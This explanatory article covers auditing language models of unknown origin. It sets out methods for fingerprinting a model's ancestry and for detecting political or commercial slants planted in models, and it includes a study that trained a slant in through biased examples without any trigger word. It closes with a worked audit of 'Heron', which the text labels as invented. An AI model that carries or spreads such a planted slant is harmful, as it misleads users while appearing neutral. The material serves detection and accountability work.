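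A model keeps its answering habits when it is given a different name. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used such habits to fingerprint models, asking 165 of them for random or favourite numbers, colours, animals and so on in four languages. Collecting all the answers cost about $34.

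Bruckner measured the distance between two models' patterns of answers, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no answer in common. Each model's closest match belonged to the same family 59.5 percent of the time, against 18.4 percent by chance. A separate test checked whether a service was running the model it named. With the threshold set to make the rates of false acceptance and false rejection equal, both were 7.3 percent.

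That rate is low enough to check one claimed identity but not to search for an unknown one. An auditor comparing a model with 164 unrelated ones at that threshold would expect about 12 false matches (0.073 × 164). Closer matches are more convincing. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model, close to the typical distance between two halves of a single model's answers (0.140) and well below that between different models (0.463). Bruckner presents the match as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

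Heavy post-training can erase the fingerprint. One of Nvidia's models, a documented descendant of Llama, came out closer to Qwen than to any Llama model. Closely related models can also be hard to tell apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that a classifier could easily distinguish some pairs but did only slightly better than chance on others.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model descends from another. They give both models the same random, unpredictable snippets of text and count how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent. The researchers therefore compare the suspected parent with a set of control models, and report descent only if it agrees with the model being tested significantly more often than every control does.

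On benchmarks with more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the descents the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so these rates may not hold for the largest models. The choice of controls also matters, because if the suspect writes code and the controls don't, any other coding model may look like its parent.

### A false alarm from similar weights

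An auditor who has the weights can compare models directly, but a careless comparison can be badly wrong. The head of the Korean company Sionic AI suggested that a rival, Upstage, might have built its model Solar Open 100B from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. According to KoreaTechDesk, he cited a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent between the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of weights that rescale the numbers passing through each layer. Upstage's chief executive called this a statistical illusion, according to Digital Today.

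Sionic AI agreed in its own later analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, that the measure was misleading. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and of similar size, so almost any two models score high. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Their correlation, which is calculated after subtracting each list's average, is −1.

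| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air, its known parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air, unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The unrelated pair had a higher cosine similarity than the pair in dispute. The low correlation removes the evidence against Upstage but doesn't prove that Solar is independent, because LayerNorm makes up only a few millionths of the model.

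Better methods use more of the model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) built a fingerprint from the internal directions associated with refusal and matched all 76 modified models it tested to the correct family. All of them came from six known families, so the test didn't include any model from an unlisted family.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Result | Main weakness |
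|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer counts | An interface that reports token counts | In the Ox Alpha case, accepted both relatives and rejected six other models | Unrelated models can share a tokenizer |
| One-word answers | Text answers | Correct family 59.5% of the time | Post-training can change the habits |
| Next-token agreement | Text answers | 90–95% of reported descents real, 80–90% of real ones found | Depends on suitable controls |
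| Refusal directions | The weights | 76 of 76 correct | Only six families to choose from |

### How RAVEN looks for slants

Without a list of suspect topics, an auditor can look for subjects on which a model is unusually firm and unusually alone. RAVEN, a method that Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) present in *Propaganda AI*, does this using only the models' answers:

1. Ask several models about a topic in many different wordings.
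2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Measure how widely each model's answers spread across the groups.
4. Compare each model's answers with those of the other models.
5. Flag a model if its own answers barely vary in meaning and the other models disagree with it.

The measure of spread is called semantic entropy. If *p* is the share of a model's answers in each group, then:

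entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose 27 of a model's 30 answers describe a protest as a foreign plot and 3 describe its causes as disputed. The entropy across these two meanings is about 0.47 bits, which is low. It would be 1.58 bits if the answers were split evenly among three meanings. The 27 matching answers are suspicious only if most other models don't describe the protest as a foreign plot.

Min and colleagues tested five families of models on 12 sensitive topics, with 360 prompts per model, and found divergences specific to one model on 9 of the topics. They also trained a model on a small set of biased examples to take a particular stance whenever a certain concept came up. The stance needed no rare code word to trigger it, so an audit that searches for odd trigger words would miss this kind of slant. The experiment shows that someone could plant such a slant, but it doesn't measure how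 often RAVEN would catch one. The 9 flagged topics don't provide that rate either, because nobody knows which of the public models' answers should count as slanted.

RAVEN's two conditions also leave gaps:

| | Other models agree | Other models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers keep one meaning** | Not flagged: a fact, or a slant they all share | Flagged: a slant, or a correct answer that the others get wrong |
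| **Answers vary in meaning** | Not flagged: shared uncertainty | Not flagged: uncertainty, or a slant mixed with refusals |

A shared slant is a realistic risk, because many models are trained on the same web text and some are trained on one another's output. Choosing models from several countries helps, but not if all of them were trained on the same state-written articles.

An outlier can just as plausibly be correct. In a group of Chinese models that deny human rights violations in China, RAVEN could flag GLM-5.3 Flash for the "Yes" it gave Vals AI, even though that is the best-documented answer in the group. A flag is therefore a reason to check the answer against facts the auditor has written down, and topics without a flag still need some spot checks.

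The mixed case is a particular problem for political audits. A model that gives the official line half the time and refuses the other half has an entropy of 1 bit, so it can look uncertain. Counting refusals separately would reveal the pattern.

### Searching for refused topics

Rager and colleagues built a program that works like a web crawler. It gets a model to list subjects the model treats as sensitive, removes duplicates, then makes six ordinary requests about each remaining subject. If the model refuses at least half, the program records the subject as refused and uses it to look for related ones. The requests are important because a model can list a subject as forbidden but still discuss it freely.

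The program was tested on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training covers 36 topics. The program found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, according to the paper's summary, though the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model what it refused to discuss found 28 and took fewer prompts.

The crawler was much more useful on a DeepSeek model. It found refusals on Chinese politics that simple questions didn't reveal, across subjects including Taiwan, protests and the pandemic. The crawler doesn't detect narrative steering, and it needs an interface that lets the auditor write the start of the model's answer, which many commercial services don't allow.

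### Comparing two models' internals

An auditor with the weights can search for differences without choosing topics. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* ran the same text through two models and trained a program to describe both sets of activations with one dictionary of features. The researchers reserved part of the dictionary for each model and shared the rest between them. An AI system then suggested what each feature represented.

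The comparison found a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama, as well as the one for agreement with the Chinese government in Qwen3. Turning up the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but turning it down had no clear effect, so it is unclear how much the feature shapes Llama's ordinary answers.

In a simulation where the researchers knew the true differences, reserving dictionary space for each model found more of them but also produced more false alarms. The researchers accept this because missing a feature is worse for a safety audit than checking an extra one. Like RAVEN, the method doesn't reveal a slant that both models have. The feature for that slant belongs in the shared part of the dictionary, where an auditor looking for differences won't see it.

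### Slants in ordinary tasks

A model that answers political questions carefully may still show a slant when someone asks for a form, a map or a computer program. Ozerov found official terms for Taiwan in routine work, and these terms can reach a finished product if nobody reviews the output.

To test for narrative steering, an auditor can request many address forms or country lists without mentioning politics and count how often the model labels Taiwan a province of China. The auditor needs to compare this count with those of other models, because ISO 3166, the international standard for country codes, uses the same label. A model that copies the standard will repeat it even if it had no political training.

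Differences in code quality would be harder to notice. In an article on Hirundo's tests, Luria reported that Chinese AI writes weaker code for Beijing's adversaries. The tests had not been independently replicated by the start of November. An auditor could check the claim by requesting the same program for a Tibetan charity, a French charity and an invented one, then having a security tool examine the code without seeing the client's name.

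Small differences take many programs to detect. Suppose 20 percent of programs for an ordinary client contain a security flaw and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 25 percent. For an 80 percent chance of finding it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of programs per client is:

n = 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

A demonstration with ten programs for each client would be almost worthless.

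### Evidence of intent

An observation is evidence that someone deliberately gave a model its slant only if it would be less likely in a model that had picked up the slant from its training data. Praise for the Chinese government in Chinese-language answers is weak evidence, because models can pick it up from state media, as Waight and colleagues showed. The observations below are more useful, but none is conclusive.

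| Observation | Why it suggests deliberate shaping | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One stock reply to many differently worded questions | Varied web text rarely teaches a single reply | The model may have learned it from another model's output |
| The model states a fact in some settings but withholds it when asked directly | The model did not lack the fact | General caution or ordinary recall failure |
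| The slant appears only after post-training | Something in post-training added it | A data supplier may have added it without the developer's knowledge |
| The slant favours one party but not close equivalents | A general habit would affect them all | Available text may be one-sided about that party alone |
| The slant is just as strong in languages with little state media | An absorbed slant is usually strongest in the language of its source | Slants can spread between languages |
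| Answers change soon after the owner objects to them | The owner had a motive and an opportunity | Another update may have come at the same time |
| Instructions or training examples request the slant | Somebody wrote them | Who approved them, and whether they caused the answers |

Only the last two come close to showing what a particular person wanted, and an auditor of an anonymous model seldom has either. The others often share a cause, so three of them together may be little stronger than one. A model's own description of its rules, such as the list that the China Media Project obtained from Qwen3, is weak evidence because the model may have made it up. Finding an internal feature that controls the slant doesn't prove that anyone intended the slant, since text the model happened to absorb in training can also produce such a feature. Rager and colleagues say that their crawler can't separate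 intended refusals from accidental ones without access to the training data.

When a model's origin is unknown, the auditor also has to ask whose intention they are judging. If the slant was already in an earlier model that this one was adapted from, the slant is evidence about the earlier model's developer. The company that adapted it may have missed the slant, or noticed it and left it in.

### A worked audit

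Suppose a company offers a hosted model called Heron and won't say where it came from. Heron and all the results below are invented, but the error rates used to interpret them come from the studies named.

The auditor starts with tests that cost a few cents. Across 20 texts of different lengths, Heron's token counts always differ from Qwen3's by 31, while the gap between Heron's counts and those of seven other model families varies. Heron therefore appears to use Qwen's tokenizer.

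Heron's one-word answers are also closest to those of a Qwen model. To interpret that, the auditor needs to know how common Qwen descendants are. As a rough guide, *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, gives Qwen as the base of 39 percent of the adapted models uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. In Bruckner's data, the fingerprint correctly classified about 73 percent of Qwen models as Qwen and wrongly classified about 16.5 percent of other models as Qwen.

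odds before the test = 0.39 / 0.61 = 0.64

odds after the test = 0.64 × (0.73 / 0.165) ≈ 2.8

probability = 2.8 / (1 + 2.8) ≈ 74 percent

The tokenizer match makes a Qwen ancestor even more likely. The auditor does not know how often unrelated models use that tokenizer and therefore leaves the match out of the calculation.

The next test comes from Nikolić and colleagues. Heron's next token matches Qwen3-8B's on 312 of 1,000 random snippets and matches that of the closest of ten unrelated models on 190. The two rates average 0.251.

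z = (0.312 − 0.190) / √(2 × 0.251 × 0.749 / 1,000) ≈ 6.3

The strictest threshold with ten controls is about 2.6, so the match to Qwen is far beyond chance. But Heron also agrees with the larger Qwen3-14B 297 times, which is too close to 312 to tell which of the two models is its parent. The auditor can't yet identify more than the model family.

The search for slants takes more work because people have to read the answers. The auditor asks Heron and five other models about 12 topics, using 30 wordings for each. RAVEN flags Heron's answers on Taiwan and on the safety of nuclear power. A check against written facts finds no slant in the nuclear answers, which gave the correct death toll for an accident where the other models' answers repeated a common error. On Taiwan, 27 of Heron's 30 answers present Beijing's claim as settled fact.

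The auditor searches for topics the model refuses and finds 16. The other models also refuse 14 of these, such as bomb-making, but not Tiananmen or Falun Gong. The auditor then asks the model for 1,100 programs for a Tibetan charity and 1,100 for a French one. The security tool finds flaws in 228 of the programs for the Tibetan charity and 219 of those for the French one. The flaw rate is 0.8 percentage points higher for the Tibetan charity, with a 95 percent interval from −2.5 to 4.2, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

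Finally, the company lends the auditor Heron's weights under a confidentiality agreement. Their correlation with Qwen3-8B's weights is 0.98 across all the large blocks, while unrelated models of the same size score about 0.01. The auditor can now compare Heron with its parent, and finds that Heron gives the word "Northfield" a much higher probability on ordinary web text than Qwen3-8B does. Northfield is a mining company in this example, and none of the 12 topics concerned mining. The auditor writes 30 questions about a river that Northfield polluted and 30 about similar cases involving its rivals.

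| Subject | One-sided answers: Heron | One-sided answers: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Northfield's pollution case | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Rivals' pollution cases | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Heron gives the same answers when the auditor runs it without hidden instructions, so the slants are in its weights. It almost certainly inherited the Taiwan slant from Qwen. The Northfield slant appeared after someone started adapting Qwen, and it doesn't extend to the company's rivals. Paid promotion could explain this, but so could training on mining documents that happened to include hundreds of Northfield's press releases.

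Xi recommends grading each conclusion and saying "cannot attribute" when the evidence runs out. The auditor's report on Heron does both:

| Task | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Heron descends from Qwen3-8B | Very high |
| | Who adapted it | Cannot attribute |
| Slants | Heron favours Beijing's account of Taiwan and Northfield's account of the pollution | High for the questions asked |
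| | Heron has no other slants | Low, because most subjects remain untested |
| Intent | Heron's developer wanted the slant on Taiwan | Low, because the parent already had it |
| | Somebody deliberately added the slant on Northfield | Moderate, until the auditor sees the training data |
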